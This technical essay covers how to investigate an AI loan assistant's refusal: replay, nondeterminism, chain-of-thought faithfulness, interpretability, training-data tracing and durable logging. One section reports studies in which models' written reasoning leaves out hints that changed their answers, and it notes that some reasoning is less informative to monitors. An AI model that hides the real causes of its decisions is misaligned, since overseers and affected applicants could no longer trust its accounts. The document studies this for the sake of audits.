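Anthropic's engineers took longer to explain the missing words. In December 2024 they had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they had added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the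 next.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so user reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the load balancing. Anthropic knew about both but lacked a clear way to match them. Labelling each response with the server group that produced it would probably have helped, because engineers could then have sorted the complaints by server group.

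Customers were worse off. If the lender had been using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic that August, and its calls had been misrouted at the average rate of 0.8%, 2,000 of its 250,000 calls a day would have gone to the wrong servers. Its manifest would not have changed, so its records for those calls would have looked like all the others. The lender can't solve this alone, but a provider could return a code for the serving configuration with each response. The customer would store the code, and the provider could look it up later. The code needn't reveal anything about the provider's systems.

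### Models that customers can no longer run

Replay also requires the model to still be available, and a complaint can easily take longer to reach court than a model stays in service. AI Central cites research from May 2026 estimating that the life of a model had fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after its release. According to TecAdmin's list, compiled on 13 November, OpenAI will remove the original GPT-5 models and o3 from its API on 11 December.

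Customers usually lose access to a retired model, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail. The model itself may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make them available again. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available afterwards as an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company made no similar commitment for later models, because running costs rise roughly in line with the number of models on offer.

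OpenAI's users have asked for something similar. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI planned to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from its developer interface on 23 October 2026. Two weeks before that date, a user proposed that the company adopt an archiving policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights, but not its training data or methods. The campaigners mostly miss talking to the model, but an investigator could also use the released weights to run it again.

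Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights is useful because it makes replay possible in principle. But it doesn't give the lender a right to have an old model run again, and it doesn't mention the old serving software. All three faults in 2025 were in that software, so a perfect copy of the weights alone wouldn't reproduce them.

The lender can partly protect itself. It could use a model with downloadable weights and archive the files along with the software that runs them. If it uses a hosted model, it could ask for a contract that gives it access to retired versions. It should also replay the cases in every open complaint before the model is retired. AI Central says Anthropic gives at least sixty days' notice of a retirement.

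### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even with the same model, instructions and documents, a replay may not give the same text. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next. The text often differs between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest score and chance plays no part in the choice.

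The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the next two additions, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different totals.

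Thinking Machines Lab shows that the changing order mostly doesn't come from a GPU's parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable sequence, which is a common explanation. If a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, the results are identical to the last bit, and running a language model doesn't normally involve operations in which finishing order matters.

The order of addition depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Servers process requests together in a *batch* because this is much faster, and the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two processors and adds their two sums. If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and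 adds the numbers in each from left to right. These are the two orders in the sum above.

The woman's application could therefore get slightly different scores at busy times than at quiet ones, because the arithmetic changes. Nobody else's data enters her case.

Usually this makes no difference, because one token is well ahead of the others. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text diverges. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, with outputs of 512 tokens. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely. After the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

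To measure how much answers to identical requests vary, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens for each answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

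Both are true, but the final answer can change as well as the wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a smaller Qwen model at three levels of server load, again at temperature 0. The text changed on 790 problems and the answer on 33 (2.5% of the total). With a version of Llama, Meta's open model, the answer changed on 16. These rates don't carry over to the lender, because loan applications aren't mathematics problems, but a borderline applicant could plausibly get a different decision because the server was busy.

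### The cost of getting the same output every time

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with standard software, 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 seconds after some improvement. The best version thus took about 60% longer than the standard software, though the company hadn't tried very hard to optimise it.

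Work in 2026 has reduced the slowdown from making outputs repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that a server running existing software produced 931 tokens a second when processing 11 requests together. When one request needed a repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415. Their own system generates text the fast way, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks only for the requests that need repeatable output. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed to go back.

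Zhao and colleagues retained most of the fast kernels and kept the batch size constant. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size doesn't change while the model generates text. It handled 15% to 324% more work than systems with batch-invariant kernels.

Xin and colleagues (November 2026) came closest to normal speed. They found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Holding constant the few values that determine this choice made outputs repeatable at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. These figures depend on tuning the system for its traffic; in one test, settings tuned for a different kind of traffic took more than four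 times as long. Even so, speed is no longer a good reason to rule out repeatable outputs for loan decisions.

The guarantee is narrow, however. Zhao and colleagues promise the same output only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model across chips all stay the same. Xin and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to one deployment with one set of fixed values. The lender would also need to have been using deterministic serving in March. If it switches it on in June, its June runs will match each other but may still differ from a March output that depended on a batch nobody recorded.

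Researchers also disagree somewhat about how far to trust these modes. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for working out which agent caused an accident, insist on running replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server because, they say, processing requests together can prevent an exact match even in batch-invariant modes. Xin and colleagues found all the deterministic modes they tested reliable at temperature 0. With random sampling and a fixed seed (the starting number for the random choices), however, one built-in mode gave different outputs whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method. Their own system avoided this by refusing any other method. The lender's assistant runs at temperature 0, so this problem matters less to it, but an idle server is still a reasonable precaution if the investigator has one available.

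### What a replay can prove

An *exact replay* reproduces the original output bit for bit. For a long text, a match is strong evidence that the recorded input, model and settings are the ones originally used, because even a small error in any of them would probably have changed at least one word.

The test is much weaker for a short output. The assistant wrote only "Refuse: income below threshold", and it would write the same words for thousands of different applications. The lender could strengthen the test by also storing the scores behind the first few tokens. Xin and colleagues compared the scores for the first 16 tokens, down to the last bit, because this reveals changes that don't affect the text. If someone had altered the payslip text in the record, a replay would be unlikely to reproduce both the words and the scores.

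An exact match doesn't prove that the call happened in March. A dishonest employee could invent an application in June, run it through the archived model and date the result to March, and the replay would still match. A failed match shows that something differs but doesn't prove dishonesty, and the investigator still has to find the cause.

Most customers of hosted models can't do exact replay, because they control neither the weights nor the server. They can do *statistical replay*, running the same input many times and counting the results. Suppose the lender replays the woman's call 200 times and the assistant refuses 188 times. The refusal rate is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to 97%. The lender can conclude that refusal was the normal response to this input, provided the model name still refers to the same model.

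It can then change one thing, such as giving the assistant the woman's own payslip instead of the stranger's. If the assistant now refuses only 3 times in 200, the stranger's payslip almost certainly explains the difference. Du and Chen test causes this way and, for hosted models, report a confidence interval together with a score for how closely the replayed actions followed the recorded ones. Logs can't show what would have happened under different conditions, so replay is worth having even when the records are complete.

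Statistical replay is poor at confirming rare events. In the Feynman experiment, 8 in 1,000 answers contained "New York City". If that had been the disputed output, an investigator who reran the prompt 100 times would have had about a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. Similarly, Anthropic couldn't reproduce its vanishing-words bug on Sonnet 4 after an extensive investigation, but it rolled back the change there anyway, since failing to reproduce a fault doesn't show that it never occurred.

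A *stored record* of the original input and output shows what the assistant actually produced in March, which replay can't. It remains usable after the provider retires the model, and it captures a one-in-a-thousand output as well as a common one. It can't show whether the output was typical or what would have changed it, and it is only as trustworthy as the system that kept it. If the lender has to choose, it should put the stored record first, because replay needs the original input. Even if replay is impossible, the lender can use the record to show the woman which payslip the assistant read.

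### Replaying an agent

Agents are harder to replay because their later inputs come from tools. Suppose the lender's staff notice in May that the document tool sometimes opens the wrong file, and they fix it. In June an investigator replays the woman's application with the live tool. It returns the right payslip and the assistant approves the loan, so the March refusal looks like a random error by the model. If the investigator used the recorded tool response instead, the assistant would see the stranger's payslip and very likely refuse again, which would point to the wrong document as the cause.

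Recorded responses are also safer, because a replay with live tools could send the woman a second refusal letter or add another search to her credit file. During a replay, the lender's software should therefore intercept every tool call and return the stored result.

An investigator can also use the recorded responses to replay one step at a time. In the March record, the request to the document tool contains the number 31-7720 instead of 31-7702. If the model wrote the wrong number, replaying the model call that preceded the request may reproduce the mistake. If the model writes the right number in every replay, the investigator should look at the software that passed the request on.

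This works only while the replay follows the original path. One different word early on can lead an agent to request a document it didn't request in March, so no stored response exists. Du and Chen therefore limit exact replay to systems with fixed weights, versioned tools and simulated environments that start from a recorded seed. The credit bureau isn't a simulation, so the lender's investigator has to stop where the replay diverges or continue with June's data. If the replay continues, the investigator should mark every later step as new behaviour, because none of it is evidence of what the assistant did in March.

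## What a model's written reasoning shows about its output

Replaying the woman's application with her own payslip can show what caused the refusal, but it takes hundreds of runs, and the model must still be available. Many current models seem to provide a quicker way to find the cause. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to write the next. If the lender's assistant used such a model, the March record might also contain a passage like "The payslip shows a monthly income of 1,140. This is below the threshold, so I should refuse."

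A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reads like a record of how the model reached its output, and researchers often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm, with 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

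*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a version of the same paper, calls an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the decision. The passage above could be entirely accurate and still fail this standard if, for instance, it left out a broker's remark elsewhere in the file that had changed the decision.

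### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers can't look up the true cause of an output, so they introduce a known influence. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When the hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long, careful-looking reasoning isn't necessarily a more complete account of what influenced the answer.

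Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Four hints described that answer, respectively, as favoured by a Stanford professor, chosen by the model itself in an earlier conversation, expected by the automated grader, and obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. The fifth put it in a fake answer key attached to the question, and the sixth only moved it to position A. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer.

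The five hints that added text did this 10,276 times. A Claude model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. Rates also varied by kind of hint. Models acknowledged the leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

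That pattern is a problem for the lender, because loan files contain opinions and earlier decisions far more often than stolen answer keys. Suppose brokers' remarks had caused 100 refusals. If the 53.9% acknowledgment rate held for loans, which nobody has shown, the reasoning would not acknowledge the remark in about 46 of them.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's. Young suggests that the gap may reflect more explicit hints, changes to the model since the first study, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement. The counting method also affects the rate. When Young accepted any telltale keyword and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3% on the same cases. Apparently the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the Claude judge often classified the argument as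 not depending on him. Each comparison used only one run with the hint and one without it, so some of the switches may have been chance. The percentages are best read as evidence that omissions are common, not as error rates that a lender could apply to its own files.

A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A lender that stored only the final answers would have lost most of this evidence.

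Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many parts at once, and any account of it in sentences must leave things out. On questions that required several steps, many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. This is a good reason not to call a model dishonest for omitting a hint. It helps an investigator less, because an honest but incomplete account can still omit the factor that decided the woman's case.

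### Reasoning about ordinary requests

The problem also appears without an artificial hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Reasoning models did this less often than others, but still did it sometimes.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a prompt that actually cause a model's behaviour. The software samples 30 responses to each prompt, most of which come from real user conversations, and another model flags anything unexpected in the responses. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples again to see which edit changes the behaviour. One prompt asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show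 on the list, every time, and cited the show's fame in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Fame may have played some part, but position mattered most and didn't appear in the reasoning.

In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as peace-seeking in 29 of 30 responses, but portrayed the character that way in only 3 of 30 when a fictional name replaced Wilson's. With Wilson's name, 27 of the 30 reasoning chains contained nothing about how the model would portray him, and none gave a false cause for the portrayal.

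A complete investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2, so the lender can afford to run one for every serious complaint.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step in a model's reasoning affected its answer. They cut the reasoning off after a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that look equally important on the page. The first made no difference. The second time, the model found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

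They also gave a small Qwen model 100 personal stories and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. When the question included no opinion, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When it included an opinion that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the opinion 95% of the time. The opinion had probably settled most answers before the model wrote its first step. But a step can be logically necessary without being consequential in this sense, because a capable model may be almost certain to take it.

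Du and colleagues tested whether other models could pick out the steps that mattered in written reasoning on mathematics problems. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of the achievable score. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of it when the answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when the answer was right. Young's Claude judge also had to decide from the text alone what an argument depended on, which is a reason for some caution about its verdicts.

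### Useful evidence that isn't a causal account

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts that nobody can take all of a model's chain of thought at face value, but suggests it might still contain enough information to be useful in practice. METR sees a chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning than as a narrative of the decision.

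It helps to read the March passage of the model's reasoning as a lead. The passage contains the figure 1,140, and an investigator who compares this with the woman's own payslip sees at once that something is wrong. The tool record then confirms the lead by showing that the document came from application 31-7720.

The scratchpad is more useful for raising suspicions than for ruling them out. If the reasoning mentions a broker's remark, the investigator can test whether the remark affected the decision. But the remark may have decided the case even if the reasoning never mentions it. An investigator therefore shouldn't clear the assistant of discrimination, for example, because its reasoning discusses only income.

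An explanation the model gives afterwards is even weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did itself, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. But they also cite Mayne and co-authors, who found that models' explanations helped people or programs predict decisions on tabular data. Loan applications are partly tabular, so the lender might get better explanations than Karvonen's experiments suggest, but it would have to check.

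Written reasoning can also vary in usefulness from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's and that auditors also need other methods.

### What the lender actually receives

Young studied the original reasoning text, which most customers of the big providers can't get. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic tested in 2025, returned its full reasoning to customers, but AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Claude 4 models return a summary instead.

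Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current guide for developers, states that no setting returns the model's original reasoning. A different model writes a summary of it. On recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the response omits the summary unless the customer asks for it. The response also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can't read this, but can send it back with a later request so that Claude can continue from it.

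OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, says that customers can't see the raw reasoning and must ask for a summary. They can also request an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which OpenAI returns by default with GPT-5.6 when it isn't storing the conversation. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature and that summaries are off by default. Even when a customer turns summaries on, a summary can be empty, for instance because the request was simple.

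Customers sometimes request a reasoning summary and don't receive one. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply said this was known and expected for the older o3 model under certain conditions, particularly when a request includes tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced empty summaries on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini under one setting. The lender's assistant uses tools on every application, so the lender can't assume that turning summaries on will fill the field.

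An empty field in the lender's log could therefore mean that the model didn't reason, that nobody asked for a summary, or that the summary failed. To tell these apart, the lender should log the setting it used and, where the provider reports it, the number of reasoning tokens. If the log records 1,024 reasoning tokens but no text, the model did reason. The lender may also want to keep the encrypted copy in case the provider later agrees to decrypt it or a court orders it to.

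When the lender does receive a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary may also omit a cause that the original text included. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a broker's remark might take up half a sentence in a long chain of reasoning, and the summarising model can't predict that an investigator will later need it. Young's rates don't cover this second loss. The lender can avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own servers and saving the original text.

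### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes by studying the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. This is part of the field of *interpretability*. Some tools break activations down into features with short labels, such as "income" or "refusal". Others use a trained model to describe the activations in sentences or answer questions about them.

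Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools. They showed an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's descriptions included a claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

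The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model. Such a quirk stands out because it appears in the activations without any matching content in the prompt. In the woman's case, income and refusal both belong in the file, so an investigator would learn very little from finding them in the activations.

The test covered only behaviour whose cause an edited prompt could reveal, and the agent could read activations but not change them. Changing them gives stronger evidence. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning. They then removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect varied a lot between layers and was largest in the middle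 to late ones. They conclude that a resemblance between the reasoning and the model's internal concepts can't establish faithfulness without such a causal test.

An experiment like this can show that an internal concept contributed to the tested model's answer. It requires the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model can't run it. For a loan complaint, it is also simpler to change the payslip and replay the call, which addresses a question the applicant would recognise, whether a different payslip would have changed the output.

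### Looking for the output in the training data

Some outputs may depend more on the training data than on the prompt. If the refusal letter had cited a six-month residence rule that the lender never had, the investigator would want to know where the model got it.

OLMoTrace, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, searches a model's training data for the words of its output (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It can search trillions of tokens by using a *suffix array*, an index that lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. A computer can find a phrase in this index much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole collection.

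*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a system finds passages of a model's output that also appear in its training data. The system splits the output into tokens. Starting at each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. It adjusts the ends of each match so that they don't cut words in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

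The match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the matching page caused the output. Many web pages give Dion's date of birth in those words, and the model might have written the same sentence without the matching page. According to the same review, the process makes it possible to identify and attribute memorised content, but "attribute" is too strong if it means finding the cause. A match makes copying plausible if it is long and unusual rather than a stock phrase.

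A missing match proves little either, because a model can reword what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many files shared, and the true source no longer came first. OLMoTrace's ranking score on these longer snippets was 30 to 45 points below a competing method's.

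Other methods try to find the training examples that caused an output even when the wording differs. *TRAK* (2023) tested one such method by training a language model further on a set of abstracts and picking out facts that the model got right only afterwards. The method then had to find the abstracts behind each fact. The benchmark counts an abstract as correct if it states the same fact, but that doesn't prove the model learned the fact from that abstract. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the document, which for a large model is far too expensive to do for one complaint.

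This also requires access to the training data. The Allen Institute publishes the data for its OLMo models, but a lender that uses a closed model would have to ask the provider to search its data. If the residence rule turned up word for word in another bank's published terms, the investigator could report the overlap and suggest copying as an explanation.

### How to label the evidence

Investigators should call something a cause only if somebody changed it, ran the model often enough to rule out chance, and saw the output change. They should label all other evidence with what it is and how they obtained it, and keep the label with the evidence when it is copied into a report. Otherwise "the model wrote that her income was too low" soon becomes "the model refused her because her income was too low".

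| Evidence | Label | What an investigator could write |
|---|---|---|
| Stored input and output | Recorded event | "The assistant received a payslip showing 1,140 and refused the application." |
| Original reasoning text | Model's written reasoning, cause untested | "Before refusing, the model wrote that 1,140 was below the threshold." |
| Provider's summary | Second-hand summary, cause untested | "The provider's summary mentions income. The original may contain more." |
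| Encrypted reasoning | Unread | "The model produced reasoning that we could not read." |
| Explanation requested in June | Later statement | "When asked in June, the model gave low income as the reason." |
| Replays with one change | Tested cause, with counts | "It refused 188 of 200 times with the stranger's payslip and 3 of 200 with her own." |
| Reading of activations | Internal lead, cause untested | "A feature labelled 'income' was active." |
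| Change to activations | Tested internal cause, for this model | "Removing the feature lowered the probability of refusal." |
| Match in training data | Text overlap, influence unknown | "The sentence about residence also appears in another bank's terms." |

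## Keeping records through crashes, overload and outages

An investigator can only label evidence that survived. When the assistant refused the woman's application at 10:42:07, the record of that call existed only in the memory of the program that had made it. The lender has to save the record to disk, and preferably also to a second machine.

### From memory to a second machine

A record held only in the program's memory is lost when the program ends, whether because of a bug, a forced restart or an operator killing a process that seems stuck.

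The program then hands the record to the operating system with a write command. The operating system usually holds the data in its own memory for a while, because combining writes is faster. The record now survives a crash of the program, but not a power cut or a crash of the whole machine. Programmers easily miss this because the write command has already reported success. Linux man-pages' *write(2)* warns that this success doesn't guarantee that the data has reached the disk. The only way to be sure is to call fsync, which forces the waiting data to disk.

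Tests can also miss a failure to force records to disk. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around an agent, includes a test that kills the process after the second of three tool results and checks that the first two survived. Software that never forced anything to disk could pass this test, because the operating system keeps running after the process dies and can still save the results.

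Even fsync depends on the hardware. PostgreSQL's *Reliability*, a documentation page for an older version of the database, describes further caches in the disk controller and the drive. Some have a battery, but others lose their contents in a power failure. The page also warns that, by default, many solid-state drives ignore the command to empty their caches. A power cut can also interrupt a write. Drives commonly write in sectors of 512 bytes, so the lender's 8-kilobyte record needs 16 of them, and the disk may be left with the applicant's name and only half her payslip. A checksum stored with each record lets the software detect an incomplete one when it restarts.

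A record on disk survives a power cut but not the loss of the disk, so the lender needs a copy on a second machine. With *asynchronous* replication, the first machine confirms the write before sending the copy, so a crash in between loses confirmed records. Arslan (2026) killed the main process of *Janus*, a system that logs and controls agents' actions, during a stream of writes and switched to its copy. The copy took over in 185 milliseconds, but one confirmed write in 40 was missing. The remaining records still passed the system's own integrity checks.

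With *synchronous* replication, the first machine waits for the second before it confirms anything. *Run Jepsen against CloudNativePG to see sync replication prevent data loss* (2025) calls this the only protection PostgreSQL has against data loss when a network failure separates the machines. In the post's 12 hours of crash tests on a two-machine cluster, only 22 of 93 runs failed, so a lender that runs a single test could easily miss such losses.

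### Answering before the record is safe

Forcing every record to disk is slow, so many systems confirm that they have received a record before forcing it to disk. NATS, a system for passing messages between programs, does this by default. According to Synadia, the company behind it, the server forces outstanding messages to disk every two minutes. A power cut at the lender's peak could destroy up to 3,480 records, though the operating system may have already written some of them to disk.

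PostgreSQL has an optional setting with a similar effect. If a crash loses transactions, the database ends up in the same state as if someone had cleanly cancelled them. This makes restarting easier, but it can mislead an investigator because nothing in the database shows that anything is missing.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why a system that answers before any durable write can't guarantee that the evidence survives a crash. If the assistant releases its refusal before the disk finishes storing the record, a power cut can fall between the two, however short the interval, and the record is lost. A faster queue shortens the interval and a background task moves the work elsewhere, but neither removes it. A cryptographic proof can't bring back data that never reached the disk.

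Beshane measured the guarantee's effect on performance with RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that checks AI requests against a policy and records each decision. He had rebuilt it because the released version of an earlier design didn't reproduce his published performance claims. He ran the test on one Apple M4 Pro computer with four threads, or four simultaneous streams of requests.

| When the system answers | Requests a second | Median delay |
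|---|---|---|
| After handing the record to the operating system | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| After forcing the record to disk | about 242 | 16 ms |

Most of the 16 milliseconds was spent in a queue. RuntimeGuard-AI writes one record at a time to keep them in order, so adding threads only lengthens the wait. The median delay was about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 32 with eight, while the total rate stayed near 243 records a second.

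The lender's peak of 29 records a second would use 12% of that capacity, so records would rarely queue and each would take a little over 4 milliseconds to write. The five calls in an application would add roughly 20 milliseconds in total, which no applicant would notice. At this volume, speed is a poor reason to send an answer before writing its record.

The lender still has to measure its own hardware. RuntimeGuard-AI's records hold hashes and a few other fields instead of 8 kilobytes of text. Xu (2026) tested more elaborate recording software for agents in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. The software completed about 42 operations a second on a Linux cloud server but only 3 on a Windows computer writing to an external USB drive. Each operation took several database transactions, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Beshane's, but the Windows setup couldn't have kept up with the lender's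 peak.

A busier service can let several waiting records share one forced write. Each caller still waits until its own record is safe, so the guarantee holds. With 256 programs writing at once, Arslan's system reached 195,393 records a second this way. He warns that the virtual disk in that test may have confirmed writes it hadn't made, so the true rate could be lower.

### Receipts and missing numbers

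RuntimeGuard-AI returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt identifies the request and its record by their hashes, gives the record's sequence number, and shows whether the forced write finished. If the system only handed the record to the operating system, the receipt marks it as not durable. The program that receives the decision can then stop, for instance by holding back a letter until it has a receipt for a durable record.

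After a crash, RuntimeGuard-AI checks its log before it accepts new requests. It removes an incomplete record at the end, since the crash may have interrupted a write. If any complete record is damaged, it rejects the log. It checks that the sequence numbers run from 0 to the last one without a gap or a repeat, so if record 5,000 is missing, the log won't open. To avoid creating a gap, the system stops when a write fails instead of skipping to the next number. Opening, reading and sorting 100,000 records took about a second, so a full day of the lender's records would take two to three seconds at the same rate.

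This check can't detect records missing from the end. If a failure removes the newest 145 records, the remaining numbers still form an unbroken run. A receipt for one of them, kept elsewhere, would reveal the loss because its number would be higher than any in the log. The lender could print a short receipt code on every refusal letter. The woman could then quote it in June, and the lender would have to produce the matching record or admit it had none.

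### Recording an action before taking it

An agent's actions need more than one record, because they change something outside the system that keeps the log. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. Arslan applies the same rule to a lending workflow, where the system must durably record a decision before paying out a loan. The whole control system added a median of 136 milliseconds to each completed four-step application in most of his runs, while the model added more than a second.

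Software can still crash after it acts but before it records the result. Suppose the lender's software records that it is about to send the woman's letter, sends it, and crashes. When it restarts, the log shows that it was about to send the letter, but not whether it did. If it sends the letter again, she may get two, but if it assumes the letter was sent, she may get none and the log would contain a letter that never went out.

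Xu deliberately caused failures like this. In 200 crash and repeat-request tests, the full version of his software never repeated an action, while simpler versions repeated actions 117 times. The full version avoided repeats by giving each action a fixed identifier that the receiving system could recognise. But when Xu turned off the step that checks the outcome with the receiving system, the outcomes of all 100 actions interrupted by a crash stayed unclear, even though none was repeated. The lender's software should therefore check with the mail system whether the letter went out, then log the result, noting that it came from a check after a crash.

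### Batches and full queues

Many companies collect their records with OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for recording what programs do. It describes each operation, such as a model call, in a record called a *span*. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the standard batching software by default sends spans up to five seconds apart and keeps at most 2,048 waiting in memory.

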